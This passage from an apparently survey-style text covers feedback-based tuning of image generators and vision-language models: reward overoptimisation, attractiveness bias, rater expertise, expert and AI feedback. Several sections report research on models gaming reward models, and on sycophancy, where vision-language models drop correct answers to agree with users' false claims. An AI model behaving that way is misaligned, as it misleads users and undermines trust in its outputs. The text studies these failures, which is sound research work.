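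The KL penalty preserved more variety but cut DAV's gain in aesthetic reward by about 40 percent. If much of that gain was spurious, this is a good tradeoff. The developer can't tell from the reward alone whether it was, and has to choose the penalty's strength by trial and error.

#### Asking for new judgements

A developer can also collect new judgements of the tuned model's own pictures and use them to update the reward model, which then learns about the kinds of pictures that tuning produces. This is slow and expensive with human raters, because they have to keep working throughout training.

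Kang and colleagues tested a version of this with an aesthetic predictor in place of people and a fixed budget of queries. Two variants of SEIKO, an existing method that combines new labels with a KL penalty, reached aesthetic scores of 7.80 and 7.49, but their ImageReward scores were −1.69 and −1.08. Two variants of Kang and colleagues' own method reached 7.87 with ImageReward scores above 1, so how a developer uses the new labels matters a good deal.

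One of the other methods trained directly on the predictor's scores, with a KL penalty, instead of using a learned reward model. It still ended with an ImageReward score of −1.35. New labels would not have helped, because its reward was already exact. The scores measured only beauty, not whether a picture matched its prompt. Ratings from people who judge only beauty would have the same limitation.

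### Pictures that all look alike

A tuned generator can produce attractive pictures and still lose much of its variety. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They describe generators that converge on a single style, give different people nearly the same face, or overexpose almost every picture.

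To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things. Each of four groups has 800 prompts:

- Portrait prompts vary age, ethnicity, gender and facial features. The measure is the average similarity between all pairs of generated faces, according to a face-recognition network, so lower is better.
- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo or Pointillism. The measure estimates how much of the range of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures cover, relative to a sample of real paintings.
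- Layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. The measure compares the positions of the objects in several pictures made from the same prompt.
- Tonal prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, brightness or contrast. The measure adds up the standard deviations of these three values across the pictures.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open text-to-image model, on HPS-v2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. The table compares the untuned model with two versions tuned by GRPO methods and one tuned by D²-Align, their own method. GenEval is a separate test that checks the objects in a picture against the prompt.

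| Version | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

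Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward but lost three quarters of the untuned model's style coverage and well over half of its tonal variety. In the sample pictures, both GRPO versions did not follow prompts for "low key" or "black and white" and produced their usual look instead. The tonal measure shows how much the pictures differ from one another, not how bright they are, so the evidence for overexposure comes from the samples.

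People noticed the loss too. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five models best delivered the variety the prompts asked for. On tonal prompts, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. Random choice would have given each model 20 percent.

#### Correcting the direction of the reward

Like CLIP, HPS-v2.1 compares a picture's vector with the prompt's vector. Chen and colleagues noticed that it gives glossy pictures inflated scores, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture. D²-Align replaces this hand-picked word with a learned vector $b$. With $e$ for the prompt's vector, it computes

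$$e_+ = \frac{e+b}{\lVert e+b \rVert}, \qquad e_- = \frac{e-b}{\lVert e-b \rVert}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

and scores the picture against $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. They set $\omega$ to 1.5. If one ignores the rescaling to unit length, $\tilde e$ is then simply $e + 2b$, so the correction shifts every prompt by the same amount in the same direction.

Training has two stages. The first adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps, with the generator fixed, to maximize the corrected score of the generator's pictures. The second trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps, with $b$ fixed.

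Chen and colleagues attribute the result to removing the reward model's bias, but the first stage suggests a simpler explanation. Because $b$ is chosen to raise the scores of untuned pictures, it probably points towards features those pictures share. The corrected reward would then favour pictures that keep those features, somewhat as a KL penalty does.

D²-Align scored better than untuned FLUX on all four measures of variety. In a separate comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, 20 evaluators chose D²-Align's picture as the best of five 48.2 percent of the time. But the main comparison is not quite fair, because the GRPO versions trained for 300 steps and reached higher rewards. A better test used the corrected reward in DanceGRPO with its usual training settings. The correction raised style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal variety from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the level of untuned FLUX.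 It also lowered the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.361 to 0.319, losing more than four fifths of the gain in the original reward.

GenEval is the closest measure of correctness in this comparison, and every tuned version scored lower on it than untuned FLUX. D²-Align lost 0.027 and Flow-GRPO lost 0.146. Tuning on predicted human preference made the pictures less accurate, and D²-Align's correction reduced that loss but did not eliminate it.

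#### Using more than one reward

Combining rewards makes it harder to raise the total by exploiting one of them. When Chen and colleagues added the CLIP score to HPS-v2.1, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score rose from 0.517 to 0.636 and its style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133, but its gain on HPS-v2.1 shrank by about two fifths. DanceGRPO's style coverage, however, fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. Chen and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on how the developer weights the rewards.

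Rewarding correctness can also have side effects. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that tuning on PickScore tends to reduce image quality, while tuning on accurate lettering slightly harms aesthetics. It proposes an adversarial reward based on a general vision model. Images produced with this reward won 70 percent of human comparisons on image quality in the PickScore experiment, but some bias from the original reward models remained.

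### Attractive faces

People dislike oversaturated pictures, so a reward model that predicted their judgements better would discourage oversaturation. A preference for attractive faces is harder to remove because the raters share it. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traced this preference from raters to reward models to generated pictures.

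In one study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told that AI had generated all of the faces, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated pictures can't explain the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the bias but didn't remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after the ranking, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

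#### From raters to rankings and scores

Public leaderboards rank generators by Elo ratings, which rise when a generator wins a comparison and fall when it loses. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate such a leaderboard 10,000 times, with the less attractive real photographs competing against the more attractive generated faces. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points instead of 34). The simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that any existing leaderboard is distorted.

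To test reward models, researchers edited 100 faces with a network that changes one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour or age. They calculated how strongly the size of each edit correlated with each model's score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another model trained on human preferences. It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, showed no such pattern.

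Editing one attribute can change others, so these correlations may not be due to attractiveness alone. But HPSv3's scores still correlated with people's attractiveness labels at 0.35 on two sets of unedited photographs. ImageReward's weaker bias may come from its rating instructions, which emphasize personal taste less.

#### From scores to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues then tuned two generators on these scores, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator on PickScore. Attractiveness, measured by a network trained on people's ratings of photographs, rose over three rounds of training for both generators. The tuned face generator also produced younger and more feminine faces than the original from the same starting noise, according to an automatic classifier, and often replaced a non-white face with a white one.

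ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the starting noise to raise the score, gave more precise counts. Among 300 faces, the classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 and from female to male for 3. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. All 300 were classified as white both before and after, so this test could not detect a shift in race.

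Optimisation conflicted most clearly with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt, but here it gave higher scores to pictures that contradicted it. Before optimisation, pictures from PixArt-α, an open generator, had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation against HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The network that predicts attractiveness agrees with human labels only 81 percent of the time, but its errors are unlikely to explain a shift as large as PixArt-α's.

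#### Removing attractiveness from the score

The team's remedy adjusts a reward model's score $S$ according to the predicted attractiveness $A$ of the face:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise the squared change in the scores plus a penalty on the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat S$, which is zero when attractiveness and the score are independent. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09.

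The correction takes little compute, but Mannering and colleagues fitted it separately for each generator, using 1,000 pictures each time. It also inherits any bias in the network that predicts attractiveness. The formula doesn't use the prompt, so it would make the same deduction when a user had asked for a beautiful face. The team tested it only on the scores of finished pictures, so it is unknown whether it would stop a generator from drifting during tuning.

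New human labels would not solve this problem, since new raters would presumably prefer attractive faces too. Better instructions might help more, but they would require collecting the data again.

### Did users ask for the narrowing?

A developer could reply that some of this narrowing is what users want. Most people who type "a photo of a face" may be happy with an attractive one, and a generator that defaults to the popular look saves them from describing it. This is a reasonable defence when the prompt leaves the look open. It also applies to the lower layout variety in DivGenBench, because a user who asks for three boats hasn't asked for a different arrangement each time.

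The narrower style cannot be defended as what users wanted when the prompt asks for something else. A user who requests a black-and-white picture, a Fauvist painting or an unattractive face has stated a preference, and the optimised models did not follow it. The lower GenEval scores are even harder to defend, since they concern the objects in the picture rather than its style. Even users who wanted the narrower style are unlikely to have wanted the wrong objects.

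The shift towards younger and more female faces lies between these cases. A picture of a young woman is a correct response to "a photo of a face", so a rater who judges one picture at a time has no error to report. The distortion appears only across many pictures, so the developer would have to measure the whole collection to detect it.

### Agreeing with a false claim about a picture

An image-to-text model can please its user by agreeing, which researchers call sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025) defines sycophancy about images as contradicting the visual evidence to agree with what the user believes or suggests. For example, a model might correctly count three footballers, then change its answer when the user insists on four.

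In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures. After the model answered correctly, the user asked it in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone to change to a particular wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5 gave in 94.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-4V gave in 31 percent of the time when the tone was suggestive and 57 percent when it was forceful. In the two model families tested in two sizes, the larger model mostly gave in more often.

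These models are old, and we can infer little about ordinary use from the rates. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), which pairs pictures with false sentences and includes newer models such as GPT-5.1, describes its benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of prevalence. In Li, Ji and colleagues' test, the user also explicitly asks for the wrong answer, so a model may comply because it follows instructions rather than because it tends to flatter.

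#### Does preference tuning cause it?

Preference tuning is not necessary for this behaviour, since LLaVA-1.5 shows it without such tuning. The model may have learned it indirectly, from training conversations written by preference-tuned models.

Most of the direct evidence on preference tuning comes from text-only models, and it is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that some forms of sycophancy increased as researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces agreement to direct preference optimisation (DPO) even when the training pairs are not about agreement, because the tendency carries over from the models that wrote the answers. But *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that agreement with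 false claims fell about tenfold from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which share a base model and differ only in their later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on whether models are sycophantic before any tuning.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It proves that tuning increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the untuned model's highest-scoring answers. This can happen even when agreeing answers have a low average score, because strong optimisation depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

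The same reward model can reduce agreement with a user's false claim under mild optimisation and increase it under strong optimisation. Suppose a user insists that a parked motorcycle has a rider, and the untuned model agrees 20 percent of the time. Every honest answer gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are clumsy and get 0, but one in ten is persuasive and gets 2. At $\beta = 1$, the exact solution lowers the rate of agreement to 13 percent. At $\beta = 0.25$, where optimisation is stronger, it raises the rate to 58 percent because the few persuasive answers have more total weight than all the others combined.

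#### Training a model to resist

Li, Ji and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA-1.5 less compliant. They prompted it to be confident, applied supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 added examples, and applied DPO with 10,000 synthetic examples. The training examples required the model to reject false claims when its first answer was right and accept corrections when that answer was wrong.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Accepts a false claim (%) | Accepts a valid correction (%) |
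|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Confident prompt | 87 | 88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25 | 42 |
| DPO | 5 | 2 |

DPO nearly eliminated agreement with false claims, but the model also rejected almost all valid corrections. It seems to have learned to repeat its first answer, whatever the picture showed. Supervised fine-tuning did best at telling valid corrections from false claims, with a difference of 17 points. All the corrections were for questions the model had got wrong, so it may have been unable to see the right answer in those pictures even after the user named it.

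*To See or To Please* (2026), which studies a broader failure to rely on the picture, reports a similar problem with preference training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One attempt trained the model to prefer answers it had given with the picture over answers it had given without it. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.1 to 71.1 percent, but the rate of answering without relying on the picture rose from 45.8 to 99.7 percent. A second attempt rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning. Complex reasoning improved by 24 points, but accuracy on hallucination questions fell from 85.4 to 46.3 percent as the model became uniformly cautious about yes-or-no questions.

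*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) instead trains Qwen2-VL to analyse the picture in detail before responding to the user's opinion, and reports that this reduces sycophancy. The tuned model was evaluated with instructions to think step by step, whereas the standard prompt called for a single word or phrase, so some of the improvement may come from the longer answer. Li, Ji and colleagues reduced agreement without any training by increasing the attention that the later layers pay to the image. This fits their finding that their three other methods also increased this attention, although for DPO the increase evidently did not help the model recognise when the user was right.

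## Whose knowledge does the feedback carry?

Raters are usually right about things anyone can count, such as when a user wrongly insists that a picture shows a fourth footballer. They are less reliable when a picture shows something few people know, because they can only reward a correct answer if they recognise it as correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a hornet moth, an uncommon moth that closely resembles a hornet. The untuned model answers "a hornet moth" and "a hornet" equally often. One rater in ten knows the moth, and the other nine choose "a hornet". The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the false answer a reward that is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Tuning at $\beta = 1$ cuts the true answer's share from 50 to 10 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would give the true answer about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

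More raters would make this worse. If three people judged the pair and the majority decided, they would choose the true answer less than 3 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 82 percent of the time, so a developer who discards disputed pairs would probably keep this one.

Reference pictures can help raters who don't know the subject well. *CuRe* (2025), a study of generated pictures of cultural artefacts, asked raters how similar each picture was to four real photographs. It also asked how likely the picture was to show the named artefact, but raters had no photographs for that question and had to rely on what they already knew. An "unsure" button helps less, because a rater who confidently mistakes a moth for a hornet won't press it.

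### Insiders and outsiders

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) found this problem in practice in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 annotators in each region. The pictures, some real and some generated, showed six common kinds of object, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Annotators marked which regions had objects and backgrounds like those in each picture.

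Outsiders often accepted generated pictures that showed a stereotype as typical of the region, while residents did not. This happened with rural scenes and rudimentary buildings in pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, and with meals of meat and potatoes in pictures of Europe. Residents were more willing to accept ordinary things with few regional marks, such as a plain bag. Outsiders also accepted some pictures made from the prompt "storefront in Southeast Asia" as storefronts when annotators in Southeast Asia did not.

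Across all the generated pictures, insiders were not consistently stricter than outsiders. People from the same region sometimes disagreed about whether a real photograph from that region showed a cooking pot. But each picture had three judges, one from each region, so a majority vote would let two outsiders overrule the person most likely to know. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes because they hide real ambiguity.

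For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays in ten countries, and made 3,637 pictures with four generators. Only people from the relevant country rated the pictures, with three raters for each. In 44 percent of the ratings, the picture did not fully match the prompt. In about half of these, the raters blamed the mismatch at least partly on something that the prompt implied but did not mention. For example, a picture of a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding can show the bride and groom but lack the sacred fire, and a rater who has never seen such a wedding would have no reason to mark it down.

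Reward models' scores reflect some of the insiders' knowledge. UnifiedReward's scores correlated at 0.31 with insiders' ratings of the match between picture and prompt, while the human raters' ratings correlated with one another at 0.38. The Qwen model that UnifiedReward started from reached 0.17. General training on human judgements therefore helped with cultural prompts, although it did not target them. The correlation doesn't show whether the improvement extends to unstated details such as the fire. HPSv2 did poorly on the overall score, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the limited range of annotators and prompts in its training data.

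### Feedback from a pathologist

If ordinary raters can't recognise the right answer, a developer can ask someone who can. Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023; not the LLaVA-RLHF team) did this with synthetic images of bone marrow cells in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*. Hospitals often can't share real medical images, and synthetic ones could replace them in research if they were biologically correct.

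The team trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real pictures, 128 for each of 16 cell types. Many of its pictures looked convincing but showed cells that could not exist, with the wrong colour or a misshapen nucleus. An expert pathologist then judged 3,936 generated pictures against seven criteria:

- the size of the cell
- the shape and size of the nucleus
- how much of the cell the nucleus fills
- the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus
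- the pattern of the chromatin, which is the DNA and protein inside the nucleus
- inclusions
- granules

Some of the criteria depend on the cell type. A band neutrophil, for instance, has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, and a segmented neutrophil has one with several lobes. The pathologist marked a picture as implausible if it violated any criterion, but did not record which one because a full checklist would have taken too long.

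The reward model is a small network that predicts the pathologist's verdict from a picture's features and its intended cell type. The team also trained it on real pictures with randomly assigned cell types, labeling a picture implausible if the assigned type was wrong. This taught the network to reject even a realistic picture if it showed the wrong cell type.

In the last step, the team used predicted plausibility as the weight in reward-weighted training, the method Lee, Liu and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion. Like them, the team also continued ordinary training on real pictures.

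#### What changed in the pictures

A pathologist then judged 400 pictures from the model before feedback and 400 from the model after it. The share of plausible pictures rose from 21 to 75 percent, with increases for all 16 cell types. The number of plausible basophil pictures rose from 4 out of 25 to all 25, but for monocytes it rose only from 3 to 10.

The baseline of 21 percent is probably too low. In the first round of labelling, the pathologist accepted 38 percent of the untuned model's pictures, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The standard must have been stricter in the second round, perhaps because the tuned pictures made the untuned ones look worse. Even from a baseline of 38 percent, the share of plausible pictures roughly doubled.

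The team also tested the tuned pictures without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They trained classifiers to recognise the 16 cell types, each on the same number of pictures, either real or synthetic, and tested them on 512 real pictures that no model had trained on. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines how many cells of each type a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that type.

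| Pictures used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, before feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, with automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, with the pathologist's labels | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, with the pathologist's labels and the relabelled real pictures | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

Feedback closed about four fifths of the gap between synthetic and real pictures, and the pathologist's labels alone closed about three fifths. Scores rose with the number of labels, and even a tenth of the labels made a clear difference. This is some of the best evidence that human feedback can make generated pictures more correct, because pictures that merely pleased the pathologist would not have helped a classifier recognise real cells.

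The synthetic pictures also became more varied. The share of real pictures with a close synthetic counterpart rose from 57 to 85 percent, whereas generators tuned on predicted preference lost variety. Continued training on real pictures may partly explain the difference.

In a further experiment, the pathologist separately labelled band and segmented neutrophils, which had shared one class in the original data. After tuning, the model could draw either kind on request, with a reported accuracy of 72 percent on the two classes. The original training pictures presumably included both kinds of cell, so the pathologist mainly contributed the distinction between them.

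The weakness of this approach is that the reward reflects very few people's judgement. Sun, Butte and colleagues note that even experienced haematologists find it hard to tell some bone marrow cells apart, so another pathologist might have classified some of them differently.

#### Medical reports without new ratings

Expert ratings are expensive, and several recent methods for writing radiology reports avoid them. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) has the model write several reports and ranks them with automatic measures that compare each one with the clinician's report. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) builds its training pairs by random sampling, with no reward model or human preferences. Both methods get their expert knowledge from reports that clinicians had already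 written.

A clinician's report can omit things that are visible in the X-ray. If the model correctly mentions a small abnormality that the clinician left out, a comparison with the report counts this as an error, and the true statement loses, as "a hornet moth" did. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) treats a finding in the report as present, but a finding missing from it as unknown rather than absent. This prevents some unfair penalties, but someone would still have to look at the X-ray again to confirm that an unreported finding is real.

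### When people see the same thing and judge it differently

People with the same knowledge can still disagree. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separated what people recognise in a picture from how they evaluate it. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture. One example is convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in mainland China with fresh, reliable meals.

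The two groups agreed on which pictures were Chinese and which were American. On a scale from −2 (Chinese) to +2 (American), the Americans placed the American pictures at +1.61 on average and the Chinese annotators placed them at +1.70. Their placements of the Chinese pictures were just as close. But when they evaluated the pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings differed by 1.77 points on average and correlated at −0.12. Annotators within each group agreed closely with each other, so careless rating can't explain the gap.

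The gap is weak evidence of how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the team chose questions likely to divide them. Even so, both groups gave clearly positive or clearly negative verdicts on 266 of the 626 pictures. A repeat with 30 pairs of real photographs found a smaller gap, and ten annotators are too few to represent two countries.

#### Who finds a picture harmful?

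Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied a larger and more varied group. For their dataset, DIVE, 637 people judged 1,000 generated pictures alongside their prompts. The team recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 groups, which combine two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 of the groups judged each picture. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought others would find it.

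| Groups compared | Harm to self, average scores | Chance that the first group scores higher | Harm to others, average scores | Chance that the first group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.33 and 1.24 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.35 and 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 1.28 and 1.27 | 0.502 |

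A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, so these effects are small, and the one for age is negligible. All of them shrink when raters judge harm to others. The instructions therefore affect how much the groups differ, as they did for attractive faces.

Small average differences can still change verdicts on particular pictures. The team simulated a typical safety review by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. The Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 pictures that the other raters would probably have passed, or about one in seventeen of the 450 pictures in the bias category.

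Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each picture, but their majority verdict missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters flagged. The team favoured pictures that had divided earlier judges, which exaggerates how often this happens. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the person who submitted the picture had called it unsafe and all five policy raters had called it safe. Rastogi and colleagues also don't know the policy raters' demographics, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of background. All the DIVE raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

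Membership of a group also doesn't predict an individual's view very well. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.24 across all raters and 0.25 among women. When the team combined age with ethnicity, the most cohesive group was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who reached only 0.33. In an example from *Back to the Communities* (2025), one of three evaluators found a generated picture of a person in Nigeria demeaning and was dissatisfied with it, while the other two did not find it demeaning and were satisfied.

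### What an average hides

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer picture A and 40 percent prefer picture B. A single reward fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ for every user. As with the glossy pictures, tuning can then make nearly every output resemble A, even though only a small majority preferred it.

A 60–40 split in votes for picture A over picture B can come from very different groups of people. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and choose B 40 percent of the time, in which case showing A to everyone does little harm. Or 60 percent of people might always want A and 40 percent always want B, in which case showing A to everyone means that 40 percent never get the picture they want. Researchers can distinguish these cases if the dataset records who cast each vote and each person judges many pairs, but not if the votes are anonymous.

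The ranking also depends on whom the developer recruits. In the second case, the gap is zero if the developer hires equal numbers from both groups. If the developer instead hires 40 people who want A and 60 who want B, B ranks first, even though nobody's preference has changed.

### Separate rewards for groups and users

One proposed solution is to give each group its own reward. Rastogi and colleagues tried a simple version of this by prompting a small open model, Gemma, to rate the DIVE pictures from the viewpoint of a particular group. The correlation with that group's ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23. However, the new prompt also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, which the original prompt had left out. This explanation may account for much of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the model can represent different groups. Agreement within groups is also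 low, so a reward for each group would still average over most of the differences between people.

A reward for each user avoids that problem but has little data to learn from. *Personalize at Test Time* assumes that everyone judges pictures on the same few dimensions and that people differ only in how much weight they give to each. In its simplest form, such a reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x, c) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, f_k(x, c)$$

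where $f_k$ is the picture's score on dimension $k$ and $w_{u,k}$ is the user's weight for it. The method needs only the weights for a new user, which it learns from that person's past choices between pairs of pictures. In the example above, the two groups would have weights of opposite sign on one dimension. The reward then guides the generator without changing its parameters, and the personalised pictures won 63 percent of comparisons with the ordinary ones.

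*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead gives a reward model some of the user's past choices. The model writes out what the user seems to care about and then judges a new pair of images, with no further training for each user.

Personalisation improves prediction slightly. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalised model predicted which of two pictures a given user would prefer 66.3 percent of the time, against 64.3 percent for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every user. Either people's tastes are mostly shared, or the model had too little information about each user to capture how their tastes differ.

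#### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep the whole distribution of judgements. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes two versions of this idea for language models. In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in the target population would. In Overton pluralism, it presents the range of reasonable answers together. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) applies distributional pluralism to survey-style questions by estimating how opinion is spread within several demographic groups and combining the estimates. Neither paper tests the idea on images.

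Common training methods make it difficult to keep people's judgements of a picture on separate criteria. *The urban right to AI* (2026) collected judgements of generated pictures of public space on several criteria that local communities had defined, and let people answer that they had no preference. But the project tuned Stable Diffusion XL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs one winner per pair, so it had to combine the criteria into a single label. The project kept the neutral answers in its evaluation and treats them as a possible reason for more discussion.

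#### Taste and fact

The main objection to personal rewards is that they work better for matters of taste than for matters of fact. If a user believes that the hornet moth is a hornet and prefers answers that say so, a personal reward model will learn to reward the wrong name. The result is the same as when a model agrees with a user's false claim, except that the user no longer has to make the claim. A distributionally pluralistic model would call the moth a hornet nine times in ten if nine in ten people did. An Overton-style answer that mentions both names would be more useful, because the user could then look them up.

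Group rewards can go wrong in the same way. A reward fitted to people outside Southeast Asia would train the model to show them the Southeast Asian storefronts they expect, including some that people in the region don't recognise as storefronts. For questions like this, the developer needs judgements from people who know the place, and should apply them to every user's pictures. A panel of these people would also show where experts disagree, which a single pathologist's labels can't do.

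A developer could therefore use one reward for correctness, based on the judgements of people with the relevant knowledge, and a personal reward for everything else. The *Jury Duty* annotators separated questions of correctness from questions of taste, but deciding which kind of question a particular disagreement involves is harder. If 60 percent of raters prefer the wedding picture without the sacred fire because it looks less cluttered, a personal reward model would treat the fire as a matter of taste.

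## Does the feedback have to come from people?

Expert judgements are expensive, and even ordinary ratings take a lot of time, so many developers get some or all of their feedback from sources other than people. In AI feedback, a model replaces the human judge. A strong model can rate a whole answer, or a weaker model can check each claim. Developers can also add known mistakes to good answers, or compare the output with a stored correct answer.

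### A stronger model's ratings

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-to-text model, as the judge. The researchers collected 82,400 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. They gave GPT-4V the picture, and it rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating became the preferred answer for DPO.

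Faithfulness to the picture makes up only a third of this average, so an answer that scores 3 for faithfulness and 5 on both other measures beats one that scores 4 for faithfulness and 3 and 5 on the others. The ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness also had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V judged helpful answers to be more faithful.

On 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76 percent of the time, exactly as often as people agreed with one another. But two people may disagree because they value different things, while GPT-4V sometimes chose the wrong answer because it had misread the picture. If it consistently misreads one kind of picture, a model tuned on its choices can learn the mistake.

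The ratings contained useful information. When the team tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, on GPT-4V's ratings, its score on a perception test rose from 1,439 to 1,540. When they ignored the ratings and always treated GPT-4V's own answer as the better one, the score fell to 1,210, partly because the model had learned to give detailed answers where the test required a specific format.

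### Checking one claim at a time

A weaker model can be a useful judge if its task is simple enough. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, several of whom had also worked on RLHF-V's human corrections, built their method on this idea. It has six steps:

1. The model being tuned answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings and different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in content.
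2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. An open image-to-text model looks at the picture and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
5. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable. Two answers with different scores form a pair, and the team keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
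6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the whole process starts again with the tuned model's new answers.

Suppose one answer describes a parked motorcycle with a tree behind it, and another describes a woman riding the motorcycle past the tree. If the judge rejects only the claim about the woman, the first answer scores 0 and the second −1, so the first wins.

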